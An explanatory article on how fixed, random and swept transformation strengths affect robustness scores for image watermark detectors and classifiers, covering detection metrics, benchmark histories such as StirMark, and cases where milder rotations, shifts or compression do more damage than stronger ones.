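# Fixed and random transformation strengths in image robustness tests

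## What a transformation test measures

A transformation test measures how well an image system still works after someone has altered the image. The alteration, or transformation, is an everyday one, such as rotating a photograph, cropping it or saving it as a smaller file. Testers apply it to a set of images, run the system on the altered copies and report the share that it gets right. Every transformation has a strength, which is a number that sets how far it goes, such as the angle of a rotation. The meaning of a published score depends a good deal on how the tester chose the strength.

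An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to an image's pixels so that a second program, the detector, can recognise the image later. If a tester rotates 1,000 watermarked images by 90° and the detector finds the mark in 990 of them, the tester can report a detection rate of 99% at 90°. That result is not enough to call the detector "robust to rotation", which would also cover smaller turns, such as the 4° someone might use to straighten a tilted horizon. Results at 90° are especially hard to generalise because a 90° turn only moves existing pixels to new positions, while a 4° turn requires software to compute new pixel values. The detector may do better or worse at 4°, and the test at 90° doesn't show which.

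Companies that run image generators use such watermarks to mark their output. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output by means that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market by then have until 2 December. Providers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* to show that they comply, and it had about 190 signatories by the end of July. *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists compression, cropping, format conversion and print-and-scan among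 the operations that a mark has to withstand, and adds that providers must test under conditions representative of real use. The guide gives no strength for any of these operations, so a provider testing whether a mark survives cropping still has to decide how much to crop.

### Accuracy, true positive rate and bit accuracy

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "dog". Its score is its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. An image of a dog still shows a dog when rotated by 30°, so the tester can reuse the old labels. Some errors have nothing to do with the rotation, so measuring its effect also requires the accuracy on upright images. A classifier that scores 80% on upright images and 72% at 30° has lost eight percentage points to the rotation.

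A watermark detector can miss a mark or report one in an image that has none. Most detectors compute a score for each image and report a mark when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked images that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked images that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. As *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains, allowing a higher FPR lets a detector detect marks after more severe transformations but causes more false alarms, and large-scale services usually keep the FPR low so that people don't have to check the hits by hand. On a billion unmarked images, an FPR of one in a million produces 1,000 false alarms, while an FPR of 1% produces ten million.

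A TPR therefore means little without the corresponding FPR. Gowal and colleagues point out that the threshold should also stay the same across transformations, since a deployed detector has only one.

Very low false positive rates (FPRs) are hard to verify by counting. *Watermarking across Modalities* sets the FPR at one in a million and, as a check, runs the detector on 100,000 natural images, with no false alarms. This offers some reassurance, but zero false alarms in 100,000 images would be unsurprising even if the true rate were twenty times higher.

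Many watermarks carry a message, a string of bits that can identify the generator or the user, for example. For these, testers often report bit accuracy, which *OSI* (2026) defines as the proportion of hidden bits that match the bits read back from the image. Guessing gives a bit accuracy of about 50%. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, uses the bit error rate, which is the proportion of bits read incorrectly, and a stricter measure that counts the whole message as lost if one bit is wrong. A detector that reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, has a bit error rate of 1% but recovers a 100-bit message intact in only 37% of images.

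Matched bits also yield a detection. Both *OSI* and *WARP* model the bits read from an unmarked image as fair coin flips, so that the number of accidental matches among k bits follows a binomial distribution, and they set the threshold where that distribution leaves a tail no larger than the chosen FPR. For one false alarm in a million the calculation requires 28 matches out of 30 bits, or 74 out of 100. With 256 bits about 65% is enough. The same bit accuracy of 80% thus means a secure detection for a long message and a miss for a short one. (The coin-flip model is itself an approximation, and Gowal and colleagues prefer to calibrate on large sets of real images because actual bits usually do not behave like fair coins.)

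*OSI* uses bit accuracy as the main measure, reasoning that TPR rises and falls with it. This is true for a single image and a fixed threshold, since more matching bits can only help, but it can fail for averages over many images. Suppose one detector reads 75 of 100 bits correctly on every image, while another reads all 100 on half of the images and 50 on the rest. Both have an average bit accuracy of 75%, but with the threshold at 74 bits, the first has a TPR of 100% and the second 50%.

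### Rotation, cropping and JPEG compression

To rotate an image, software works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it computes where that point lay in the old one, and the answer usually falls somewhere between four old pixels. Interpolation supplies a value. The common bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four: if the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down, the new value is

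(1 − a)(1 − b)v₀₀ + a(1 − b)v₁₀ + (1 − a)b v₀₁ + ab v₁₁,

where the v's are the four old pixel values. Averaging blurs fine detail, and a watermark often consists of fine detail. Imagine a mark that brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by two grey levels in a chequerboard pattern. Where the point falls midway between four pixels, two additions and two subtractions cancel and nothing of the mark remains. At 90° on a square image every point falls exactly on an old pixel, and there is nothing to average.

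Rotation also moves the watermark. In an image 512 pixels wide, a 5° rotation shifts the middle of each side by about 22 pixels, so a decoder that expects a given bit at a given place reads the wrong part of the pattern. *AnchorMark* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this misalignment as the main reason why rotation defeats watermarks that tie each bit to a position. Rotation also leaves empty corners in the frame, which the software must either fill or crop out. Cropping to the largest upright square after a 10° rotation leaves about 75% of the area. Two tests that both report a 10° rotation may therefore apply rather different transformations, depending on how they handle the corners.

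Cropping keeps a window of the image and discards the rest. The pixels in the window keep their values unless the software then enlarges the window to the original image size, which again requires interpolation. The strength of a crop is the share of the image it removes, but papers report it differently. In *Where is the Watermark?* (2025), a cropping strength of 70% means that the crop removes 30% of the area. Measuring by side instead of area adds to the confusion, because a crop to half the width and half the height leaves a quarter of the image.

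JPEG compression makes a file smaller by discarding detail that the eye barely notices. The encoder separates brightness from colour and divides each into blocks of 8×8 values. For every block it computes 64 coefficients, which measure the amount of different wave patterns in the block, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, which permanently loses information. The quality setting, a number from 1 to 100, scales the step sizes. A lower quality makes the steps larger and the transformation stronger. In the widely used libjpeg software, quality 50 uses a standard table of step sizes unchanged, quality 80 shrinks them to about 40%, and quality 25 doubles them.

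Suppose a coefficient is 32 in the original image and the watermark raises it to 37. At quality 50, the step is 16, so both values round to two steps and the decoder restores both as 32, which erases the mark from this coefficient. At quality 80, the step is 6, so 32 rounds to five steps and 37 to six. The decoder restores them as 30 and 36, so they still differ.

### The failure curve

A little notation makes it possible to compare tests. Let x be an image and θ the strength of one transformation, taken from a strength range, the set of strengths that the benchmark allows. Let f(x, θ) equal 1 if the system fails on x at strength θ, and 0 if it succeeds. A classifier fails when it returns a wrong label; a detector fails when it misses the mark at the chosen threshold. For test images x₁ to xₙ the failure curve is the share that fail at each strength:

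p(θ) = (1/n) × [f(x₁, θ) + f(x₂, θ) + … + f(xₙ, θ)].

Accuracy and TPR at strength θ are then both 1 − p(θ). If a detector misses 40 of 1,000 marked images at 10°, p(10°) is 0.04 and the TPR at 10° is 96%. Bit accuracy is a graded score, so defining f from it requires a threshold.

Qian and colleagues measured average bit accuracy at four rotation angles, rotating images in both directions and averaging the results. RivaGAN adds its watermark to a finished image, Stable Signature builds the watermark into the last stage of an image generator, and Gaussian Shading hides the message in the random noise a generator starts from.

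| Average bit accuracy | ±5° | ±10° | ±30° | ±60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 99.7% | 99.0% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| Stable Signature | 96.2% | 72.3% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Gaussian Shading | 56.6% | 55.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |

These are average scores, and computing a failure curve would require the results for individual images. The averages still show how much the scores depend on the angle. At 5°, RivaGAN and Stable Signature are less than four points apart, and a reader might call both robust. At 10°, the gap is almost 27 points. By 60°, all three score close to chance.

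A fixed-strength test transforms every image at the same preset strength and reports one point of the curve, p(θ₀). *ONRW* (2026), a typical example, rotates images by 25° and by 90°, compresses them at JPEG quality 80 and 50, and scores the results by bit accuracy. A random-strength test draws each image's strength from a stated distribution over the range and reports a single figure, which estimates the average of p(θ) under that distribution. *Spread them Apart* (2025) draws the rotation angle uniformly from −10° to 10°, so its figure does not measure robustness to a 25° rotation. A sweep reports results separately at many strengths and so traces the curve.

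*Where is the Watermark?* tests its detector over a range of crop sizes. At an FPR of about 1%, the TPR stays above 90% on every dataset when up to 30% of the image area is removed, and is between 76% and 91%, depending on the dataset, when half is removed. Readers can therefore look up the result for the amount of cropping they expect.

Researchers often run many fixed-strength tests and publish an average. *Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) tests a watermark called VectorMark on 30 geometric settings, including flips, crops, perspective changes and rotations from 5° to 15°. It reports an average TPR of 98.5% on one set of photographs, at an FPR of one in a million. That is a strong result at a demanding threshold, but it doesn't cover rotations beyond 15°. The average can also hide a weak result at one setting. If all 30 settings count equally, the detector could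 average 98.5% by finding every mark at 29 settings and missing 45% of the marks at the other. The paper also publishes the separate results, so readers can check for this.

Even a complete failure curve shows only how many images fail at each strength, not which ones. If 10% fail at 5° and 10% fail at 20°, these may be the same images or entirely different ones, so "worst case" can refer to several different numbers.

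## Testing at one fixed strength

Watermark researchers began using shared lists of fixed-strength tests in the late 1990s, mainly to make their results comparable. Petitcolas and Anderson (1999), in *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, complained that most papers used their own pictures and tests, so anyone who wanted to compare two methods had to re-implement them first. They proposed a benchmark based on StirMark, a free program that makes a standard set of altered copies of a watermarked image. The tester runs the detector on each copy and counts the successes.

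### From StirMark's lists to current papers

StirMark 3.1 made a first benchmark possible in January 1999, according to the information hiding homepage's *Stirmark Benchmark 4.0*. These are the main strengths that Petitcolas and Anderson published that June:

| Transformation | Strengths |
|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 90, 85, 80, 75, 60, 50, 25, 15, 10 |
| Rotation | −2°, −1°, −0.5°, 0.5°, 1°, 2°, 5°, 10°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 90° |
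| Cropping, share removed | 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% |
| Scaling of width and height | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 |
| Shearing | 1%, 10% |
| Deleted lines and columns | 1, 5, 10 |

Most of the geometric tests run twice, with and without JPEG compression at quality 90, because artists tend to save a picture as a JPEG after editing it. The rotation tests also run with and without rescaling to the original size, which makes 48 rotated copies of every image. The program can also bend an image slightly by random amounts, which is a different kind of test. Petitcolas and Anderson knew that a photograph at JPEG quality 10 has little commercial value, but they included that level because some systems survived it and a broad scale makes the comparison more accurate.

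A list this long comes close to a sweep, but the published scores average over it. Digimarc's commercial software scored 65% for JPEG, where success meant recovering the whole message without error. A system would score about the same, 67%, if it succeeded on every image at the six mildest qualities and failed at the other three, or if it succeeded at all nine qualities on two thirds of the images and at none on the rest. The average also depends on which strengths are in the list. Half of the twelve angles are 2° or less in either direction, so a system that works only at those angles still scores 50% for rotation.

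In *Fair evaluation methods for image watermarking systems*, Kutter and Petitcolas condense the results further, into a single mark out of 20. They wanted this mark because buyers of commercial software often cannot adjust its parameters, and a generic test lets them compare products without technical details. They also recommend a sweep, with the bit error rate plotted against the strength, and count this graph among the most important ones.

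ImageNet-C has played a similar role for image classifiers since 2019. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made it by applying corruptions such as noise, blur and JPEG compression to photographs from the ImageNet collection, each at five fixed severity levels. They chose the parameters for these levels separately for each corruption, so level 3 blur and level 3 JPEG compression have no common unit. A classifier may do better on one than on the other only because that corruption is milder at level 3.

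Many watermark papers now use far fewer strengths than StirMark did. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) tests nine alterations at one strength each, plus one combination. *ONRW* (2026) uses twelve settings.

| Transformation | Stable Signature | ONRW |
|---|---|---|
| Crop ratio | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Rotation | 90°, in a side experiment | 25°, 90° |
| Resize ratio | 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |
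| JPEG quality | 50 | 80, 50 |
| Brightness factor | 2.0 | 1.5, 2.0 |
| Contrast, saturation and sharpness factors | 2.0 | – |
| Filter | median, width 7 | mean, width 3 |
| Noise | – | uniform, −10 to 10 |
| Text overlay | random position | – |

In the Stable Signature tests, a crop ratio of 0.1 keeps a tenth of the image area. The combined transformation consists of a crop to half the area, a brightness factor of 1.5 and JPEG quality 80. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), the successor to Gaussian Shading, also tests each transformation at one fixed strength, with a Gaussian blur of radius 3 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

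Some of these settings involve chance but still use a fixed strength. ONRW's noise changes each pixel by a different random amount, but the limits of −10 and 10 are the same for every image. The text overlay is placed at random, but its strength does not vary. Other tests choose the strength at random, and the name of a transformation can be the only hint that they do. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), whose method hides a pattern of rings in the noise that an image generator starts from, lists "color jitter" among its transformations, alongside crops, flips, rotations and noise. In Torchvision, a widely used image library, the function of that name picks the size of the colour change at random from a range. A reader who assumed the setting was fixed would compare its results with those of the wrong tests.

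### What a fixed setting is good for

A test at a fixed setting is easy to reproduce. With a setting such as "JPEG quality 50", anyone with the same images and software gets the same altered files, provided the transformation itself involves no chance. Reproducing a random-strength test also requires the range and distribution of strengths and, for an exact repeat, the random seed. Without the seed, the score changes from run to run. If each of 1,000 images has a 10% chance of failing at a random strength, the standard deviation of the failure share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, even with the same images and detector. Fixing the strength removes this variation. The score still depends on the choice of images and secret keys, which is why Kutter and Petitcolas advise repeating every test with different keys, and why Fernandez and colleagues average over ten keys with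 1,000 images each.

Testing at one fixed strength also takes little compute. The detector runs once per image, compared with 30 times in a sweep over 30 strengths. When an image fails, a developer can reproduce the failure and look for its cause.

The benefit that Petitcolas and Anderson cared about most, comparison across papers, is real but has limits. Four of the settings above appear in both papers, and *ONRW* includes Stable Signature among the methods it measures. The same method at the same nominal strengths gives these average bit accuracies:

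| Setting | Measured by Fernandez and colleagues | Measured in *ONRW* |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 99% | 99% |
| Crop ratio 0.1 | 95% | 92% |
| Brightness 2.0 | 97% | 96% |
| Resize ratio 0.7 | 91% | 96% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 88% | 84% |

The figures differ by one to five points. Fernandez and colleagues use 512 × 512 pixel images from their own generator, while *ONRW* uses 256 × 256 images, and the difference in size or source could affect the results. Shared settings let readers see the discrepancy, but a gap of three or four points between methods from different papers is poor evidence that one is better.

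### From one severe strength to a whole range

Few readers care about a 25° rotation as such. They want to know whether a watermark survives rotation, and a result at one severe angle supports that claim only through an argument. Written out, it has three premises:

1. **Pass.** The image passes at strength s.
2. **Severity.** The strength s is at least as great as any that the image will meet in use.
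3. **Monotone failure.** An image that fails at one strength also fails at every greater strength.

It follows that the image passes at every strength that will be applied to it. If it failed at some milder strength, then by monotone failure it would also fail at s, but it passed at s. The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false.

The same reasoning gives an exact result for a whole set of test images. As before, f(x, θ) is 1 if image x fails at strength θ and 0 if it passes, and p(θ) is the share of images that fail at θ. The per-image worst case, W, is the share of images for which at least one strength in the range causes failure:

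W = (1/n) × [max f(x₁, θ) + max f(x₂, θ) + … + max f(xₙ, θ)],

where each maximum runs over all strengths in the range. Let s be the greatest strength in the range. With monotone failure, W = p(s).

To prove this, take any image x. If x fails at s, its maximum is 1, because s belongs to the range. If x passes at s, it also passes at every smaller strength, since a failure there would imply a failure at s, so its maximum is 0. In both cases the maximum equals f(x, s). Averaging over all n images gives W = p(s).

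When failure is monotone, a tester who runs the detector once per image, at the extreme strength s, therefore learns as much about the worst case as one who tries every strength in the range. In that case, the failure curve also never falls as the strength grows, so no single strength causes more failures than s.

### When failure is not monotone

Without monotone failure, half of the proof survives. An image that fails at s still counts towards W, so W can never be smaller than p(s). The difference between them is the share of images that pass at s and fail at some milder strength:

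W = p(s) + (share that pass at s but fail elsewhere in the range).

Suppose 40 of 1,000 images fail at 25°, and 60 others fail at 5° but pass at 25°. The extreme-strength test gives a failure rate of 4%, while the per-image worst-case failure rate is at least 10%. The error always makes the system look more robust than it is. Its size can't be determined from the test at s alone, because every image that passes at s could in principle fail at another strength.

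Gowal and colleagues, who built Google's SynthID-Image, object to fixed-strength tests, including those in Stable Signature and Gaussian Shading. They grant that the usual settings are rather strong, but argue that a method isn't guaranteed to be weakest at those settings. For example, neural networks may be less robust to small rotations than to rotations of 90°, 180° or 270°.

Whether the objection applies depends on the method. In the *ONRW* measurements on photographs from the COCO collection, Stable Signature's bit accuracy is 64% at 25° and 51% at 90°, as one would expect if greater angles do more damage. For another method, SSL Watermark, it is 91% at 25° and 97% at 90°. Someone who tested only at 90° would have picked the harder angle for one method and the easier angle for the other. (Gowal and colleagues have a "worst" setting of their own, which sets each transformation to its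 most severe value, typically an end of its range. It rests on the same premise as the tests they criticise.)

If the failure curve from a sweep falls anywhere, some image must have failed at one strength and passed at a greater one, so monotone failure is false. A rising curve does not prove that monotone failure holds, because it shows only how many images fail at each strength, and different images may fail each time. To confirm monotone failure, the tester has to track individual images from one strength to the next, and the result applies only to the strengths in the sweep.

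Many ranges also extend in both directions from the unaltered image. A photograph can tilt left or right, and a brightness factor can be below or above 1. Failure then has to be monotone on each side separately, and the tester has to test both ends, which is why StirMark includes small angles in both directions. Suppose 3% of images fail at −30° and 4% at +30°. If failure is monotone on both sides, the per-image worst-case failure rate is between 4%, if every image that fails at −30° also fails at +30°, and 7%, if no image fails at both. Reporting only the higher of the two figures can therefore understate the worst case.

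The argument also applies only to what the strength measures. For a crop, the strength is the share of the area removed, but the window's position determines what remains. Fernandez and colleagues observe that position itself hardly matters but content does, and that no detector can read their watermark from a crop of blue sky. A mark can therefore survive a severe crop around the main subject but be lost in a milder crop that keeps only the sky.

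Combinations of transformations cause a similar problem. Fernandez and colleagues report that at a false positive rate of one in a billion, Stable Signature detects 84% of images after a crop to a tenth of the area. It detects only 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression, even though the crop keeps half of the area and the other two changes are also milder than in the separate tests. Petitcolas and Anderson had found the same problem in watermarking software of the 1990s, most of which survived rotation, resizing and compression separately but failed when they were combined. So even if failure is monotone in each strength, passing at every separate extreme is weak evidence that a watermark will survive cropping, brightening and compression together.

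### When the tested strength is not severe enough

The severity premise is about the world, so testing the detector cannot establish it. Without that premise, the argument still covers strengths up to s, but not beyond. Performance can drop steeply past that point, as RivaGAN's did between 10° and 30° in measurements by Qian and colleagues. A test at 10° alone would have made the watermark look almost perfect.

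Kutter and Petitcolas write that the right strengths depend heavily on the application. They report that, in professionals' experience, JPEG qualities down to about 70 are reasonable. A test at quality 50 leaves a comfortable margin for a photo agency whose customers stay above 70, but it is too weak for a website that recompresses its uploads at quality 40.

Data on actual use would settle which strengths to test, but a developer rarely knows everything that will happen to an image once it is online. Gowal and colleagues instead count a strength as reasonable if human raters judge that the transformed image still has reasonable quality and the same meaning. This changes the claim slightly, from surviving what people do to images to surviving transformations that leave the image worth having. The new claim can be checked without knowing how people will edit their pictures, but it depends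 on the raters and where they draw the line between a poor image and a useless one.

Testing at a higher strength adds a margin only if larger values on the strength scale mean more severe transformations. A 90° rotation is larger than a 25° rotation, but it avoids the interpolation that a 25° rotation requires. In such cases the larger number satisfies the severity premise only nominally, and the argument depends entirely on monotone failure.

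### Training on the tested strengths

Fixed settings have another weakness because of how developers train modern watermarks. During training, the software embeds a message, distorts the image, and adjusts the neural networks so that the decoder can still read the message. If training uses the same few distortion strengths as the later test, the watermark may score better at those strengths than at the ones in between.

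Fernandez and colleagues test Stable Signature at some of the same strengths they use to train its extractor. In training, they crop the image, resize it or leave it alone, using a ratio of 0.3 or 0.7 for each crop or resize. Half of the time, they then compress the result at JPEG quality 50 or 80. Their robustness tests use new images but repeat three of these strengths: a resize ratio of 0.7, JPEG quality 50 and, in a test that combines transformations, JPEG quality 80.

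Training of this kind lowers the average error over the strengths that occur in it, but nothing in the procedure corrects errors at other strengths. As an extreme example, imagine a decoder that reads every image twice, once as it is and once after turning it back by 25°, and keeps the better result. It would do as well at 25° as on upright images. At 12°, one reading would be off by 12° and the other by 13°, and Stable Signature's results at 10° showed that an error of about that size can seriously reduce accuracy. Training a network only on upright images and 25° rotations would not require it to do better than this imaginary decoder, although it might do so anyway, since networks often carry over some of what they learn to nearby cases.

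Fernandez and colleagues measured how much training on a transformation contributes. They trained small extractors for 16-bit messages with and without particular transformations, used them to watermark an image generator, and tested 1,000 generated images:

| Average bit accuracy | Crop 0.1 | Brightness 2.0 | Rotation 90° | JPEG 50 | Resize 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation absent from training | 100% | 99% | 56% | 50% | 48% |
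| Transformation present in training | 100% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 91% |

Training makes no difference for crops and brightness, but it raises the scores for the other three transformations from near chance to 90% or more. Learning to withstand compression is the purpose of the training, so the 40-point gain on JPEG does not mean that the score is inflated by 40 points. The score is inflated only by whatever the extractor gains at quality 50 but not at, say, quality 65 or 40. Measuring that requires a test at strengths left out of training, which this experiment does not include for JPEG. The full-size extractor was tested at one unfamiliar strength, a crop ratio of 0.1, and scored 95%, higher than at the familiar resize ratio of 0.7 or JPEG quality of 50. But crops are harmless to this extractor even without training, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar strengths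 of compression or rotation.

Differences in training can also distort comparisons between methods. ONRW adjusts each image during embedding while a simulated layer crops, rotates, resizes, brightens or compresses it. These five transformations make up ten of its twelve test settings. Removing the layer lowers ONRW's average bit accuracy from 96.5% to 86.8%. With the layer, ONRW leads Stable Signature by an average of almost 11 points over the twelve settings on COCO. More than half of that lead comes from the two rotations, and without them the average lead is under 6 points. Stable Signature's standard training contains no rotation, and the small extractor in the table reached 99% at 90° once its training included rotation. Much of ONRW's lead may therefore reflect whether developers prepared for rotation, rather than how well each embedding method resists it.

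Testers can easily check whether a model has overfit to its training strengths by adding a strength that training did not use. If training used JPEG qualities 50 and 80, a much lower score at 65 than at either would be a clear sign of overfitting.

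## When a milder transformation does more damage

Drawing conclusions about a whole range of strengths from a test at one severe strength assumes monotone failure, meaning that an image that fails at one strength also fails at every greater one. Some transformations break this rule because a larger setting can damage the image less than a smaller one. In other cases the damage increases steadily, but a neural network can fail at one strength and succeed at a greater one.

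### Rotation

Simple geometry shows why a quarter turn can be gentler than a slight tilt. Suppose software turns a square image by an angle θ between 0° and 90° and crops away the empty corners. An upright square of side s just fits inside a turned square of side 1 when s(cos θ + sin θ) = 1, so the share of the area that remains is

s² = 1 / (1 + sin 2θ).

This is 85% at 5° and 50% at 45°, but it is back at 85% at 85° and reaches 100% at 90°.

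Interpolation does most of its damage within the first few degrees of rotation. When a new pixel falls a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between four old ones, bilinear interpolation multiplies the chequerboard mark by (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). Over a large image, a turn of 5° spreads a and b about evenly between 0 and 1. Each factor then has an average absolute value of one half, so the mark keeps about a quarter of its strength. It also keeps about a quarter at 40°, but at 90° it keeps its full strength.

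The content, however, changes more at 90°. A standing dog appears on its side, and almost every bit is in the wrong place for a decoder that reads each one from a fixed position. Whether 5° or 90° is harder depends on which of these effects the system handles worse. That may be why *ONRW* found that SSL Watermark was easier to read at 90° than at 25°, while Stable Signature was harder to read at 90°.

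The evidence for classifiers is weaker than it appears. Gowal and colleagues suggest that small rotations may be harder than quarter and half turns, but neither of the two studies they cite tested turns that large. One stopped at 10° and the other at 30°. The studies do show how failure varies among small angles.

The study that stopped at 10° is *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018). They applied rotations in steps of one degree, along with shifts of up to three pixels, to correctly classified images and computed the correlation between the size of the angle and the rate of failure. For ordinary networks it was 0.28 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.07 on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, so the angle barely predicted failure on photographs. Failure could still be monotone, because the correlation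 would also be close to zero if every image failed either at all angles from 1° upwards or at none.

Dumont and colleagues also tested networks designed so that when the input turns by 90°, the internal feature maps turn with it. On CIFAR-10, this design lowered the rate at which small rotations fooled the classifier from 77.9% to 52.1%. If the last layer of such a network also averages over the four orientations, a 90° turn should leave the label unchanged, apart from small asymmetries in how the layers sample the image. An image classified correctly when upright but incorrectly at 5° would then be classified correctly at 90°.

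The study that tested rotations up to 30°, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), has the more direct evidence. It plots which angles between −30° and 30° led a classifier to mislabel each of 50 random ImageNet photographs. It includes similar plots for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and describes the set of fooling angles as "nonconvex and not contiguous". That description would also fit monotone failure, where a classifier that fails at one angle fails at every larger angle in the same direction, because the fooling angles could still form two separate blocks, one at each end of the range. The plots contradict monotone failure only where a photograph is mislabeled at one angle and labeled correctly at a larger one in the same direction, for example at 8° and 14°.

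Other results in the paper suggest that such gaps are real. For individual images, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, against rotation and shift. The plots have many separate peaks. A search that always moved toward higher loss, run for 200 steps per image, missed many failures that they found by trying every combination on a grid. If the loss simply grew with the angle and the shift, this search would have ended at the edge of the range and found the worst case there. On MNIST, large flat regions also hindered the search. The classifiers still failed when a larger black canvas kept the whole image in view, so losing the corners did not cause the failures.

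A classifier can mislabel a photograph rotated by 8° and label it correctly at 14° because it returns the label with the highest score, and the scores change with the angle. As the photograph turns, the scores for "dog" and "wolf" both rise and fall, and where they are close, which one is higher can change several times.

*Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) gives evidence that right angles are special. It describes a network that turns tilted photographs upright and does better on images turned by 0°, ±90° or 180° than on images turned by other angles. The paper calls the reason unclear. It suggests that the network has learned a preference for the horizontal and vertical lines of horizons and buildings, which are still horizontal or vertical after a quarter turn, but says that this doesn't explain all of the curves in its results.

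Another possible reason is JPEG compression, which leaves a faint grid of 8×8 blocks. A 5° turn tilts the grid, while a 90° turn maps it onto itself. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) found that networks can use this cue. On textures saved at JPEG quality 90, 75 and 50, a network estimated the angle to within 5° in 42%, 78% and 96% of cases, ignoring errors of whole quarter turns, against 11% by chance. For a network trained on upright JPEG photographs, the pixel pattern may therefore be unfamiliar at 5° but familiar at 90°. The experiment didn't test whether an unfamiliar pattern causes classification errors.

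The BitMark watermark can fail more often under a smaller rotation than under a larger one. Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (*BitMark for Infinity*, 2025) designed it for Infinity, an image generator that composes pictures out of bits. BitMark nudges the bits towards certain short patterns, and its detector converts an image back into bits and counts those patterns. They rotated images by random angles within four ranges and measured the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the average TPR over the angles that each wider range adds, assuming that they drew the angles uniformly.

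| Range of angles | TPR | Implied TPR at the added angles |
|---|---|---|
| ±20° | 99.9% | – |
| ±30° | 87.4% | 62% between 20° and 30° |
| ±40° | 70.0% | 18% between 30° and 40° |
| ±50° | 56.8% | 4% between 40° and 50° |

With about 1,000 images per range, the last implied figure has a standard error of about ten points, but the collapse is clear. Kerner and colleagues report that detection rises again at 180°. The recovery can't extend over many angles. In another test, with random angles between 0° and 180°, the TPR was 20.1%. If the watermark strength was the same, the average TPR beyond 50° was only about 6%. A tester who took 180° as the extreme would therefore be measuring within a narrow range of angles where detection is better.

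Kerner and colleagues attribute the weakness at large angles to the training of Infinity's autoencoder, which converts between images and bits. They do not explain the recovery at 180°. A 180° turn preserves pixel values and keeps horizontal lines horizontal, and either could help. Preserving pixel values does not seem to be the full explanation, because a 90° turn also does this and the paper mentions a recovery only at 180°.

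### Translation

A shift by a whole number of pixels involves no interpolation, so if a smaller shift does more damage than a larger one, the cause must be the network or the edges of the image. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested such shifts on 24 classifiers, made up of twelve network designs, each trained in two ways. They shifted the crop window within each video frame, which avoids empty borders. They measured robustness as the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly after the shift.

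The classifiers were about as robust to a shift of 16 pixels as to a shift of one, and more robust to shifts of exactly 4 and 8. Gu and colleagues suggest that the results at 1 and 16 were similar because random crops during training had accustomed the networks to displaced objects. They think the better results at 4 and 8 are probably due to the networks' convolutional design.

A larger shift of the image can disturb the early stages of a convolutional network less than a smaller one. The network slides small filters over the image and, at several stages, keeps only every second result in each direction. After two such halvings the kept results are 4 pixels apart, and after three they are 8 apart. If the image moves by exactly 4 pixels, the results after two halvings move by one place and keep their values. If it moves by one pixel, the network samples the image at new points and the values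 change.

This accounts for 4 and 8 but not for 16, which is also a multiple of 4 and 8 and should preserve even more stages. The larger shift brings more new material in at one edge and pushes more out at the other, which may cancel the advantage. Gu and colleagues did not test this mechanism, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. Whatever the mechanism, a model can look more robust in a translation test at 8 pixels than in one at a single pixel.

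### JPEG compression, resizing and cropping

With compression, damage comes closer to rising steadily with strength. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that a watermark is easiest to hide in faint, fine detail, and lower JPEG quality discards more of that detail. In *Where is the Watermark?*, detection is nearly perfect at JPEG qualities 90, 70 and 50, but the AUC falls to 0.83 at quality 30. (The AUC is the probability that a random watermarked image scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 means guessing.) *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) also reports worse results as quality drops from 75 to 30. In neither sweep does milder compression clearly do more damage. However, two sweeps are a small sample, and neither paper addresses detectors that recognise AI-generated images without a watermark.

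Reversals are easy to construct for a single coefficient. In the earlier example, a watermark raises a coefficient from 32 to 37, and compression at quality 50, with its step of 16, erases the difference. At quality 33 the step is 24, so 32 rounds to one step and 37 to two. The decoder restores them as 24 and 48, so the mark survives the stronger compression.

The two values remain different after rounding only if a rounding boundary falls between them. If the coefficients are evenly spread and the values are 5 apart, this happens for about 31% of coefficients (5/16) with a step of 16 and about 21% (5/24) with a step of 24. A watermark spread over thousands of coefficients therefore survives in fewer of them as the steps grow, and detection falls on average, as expected. An individual image close to the detection threshold could still fail at quality 50 and pass at 33.

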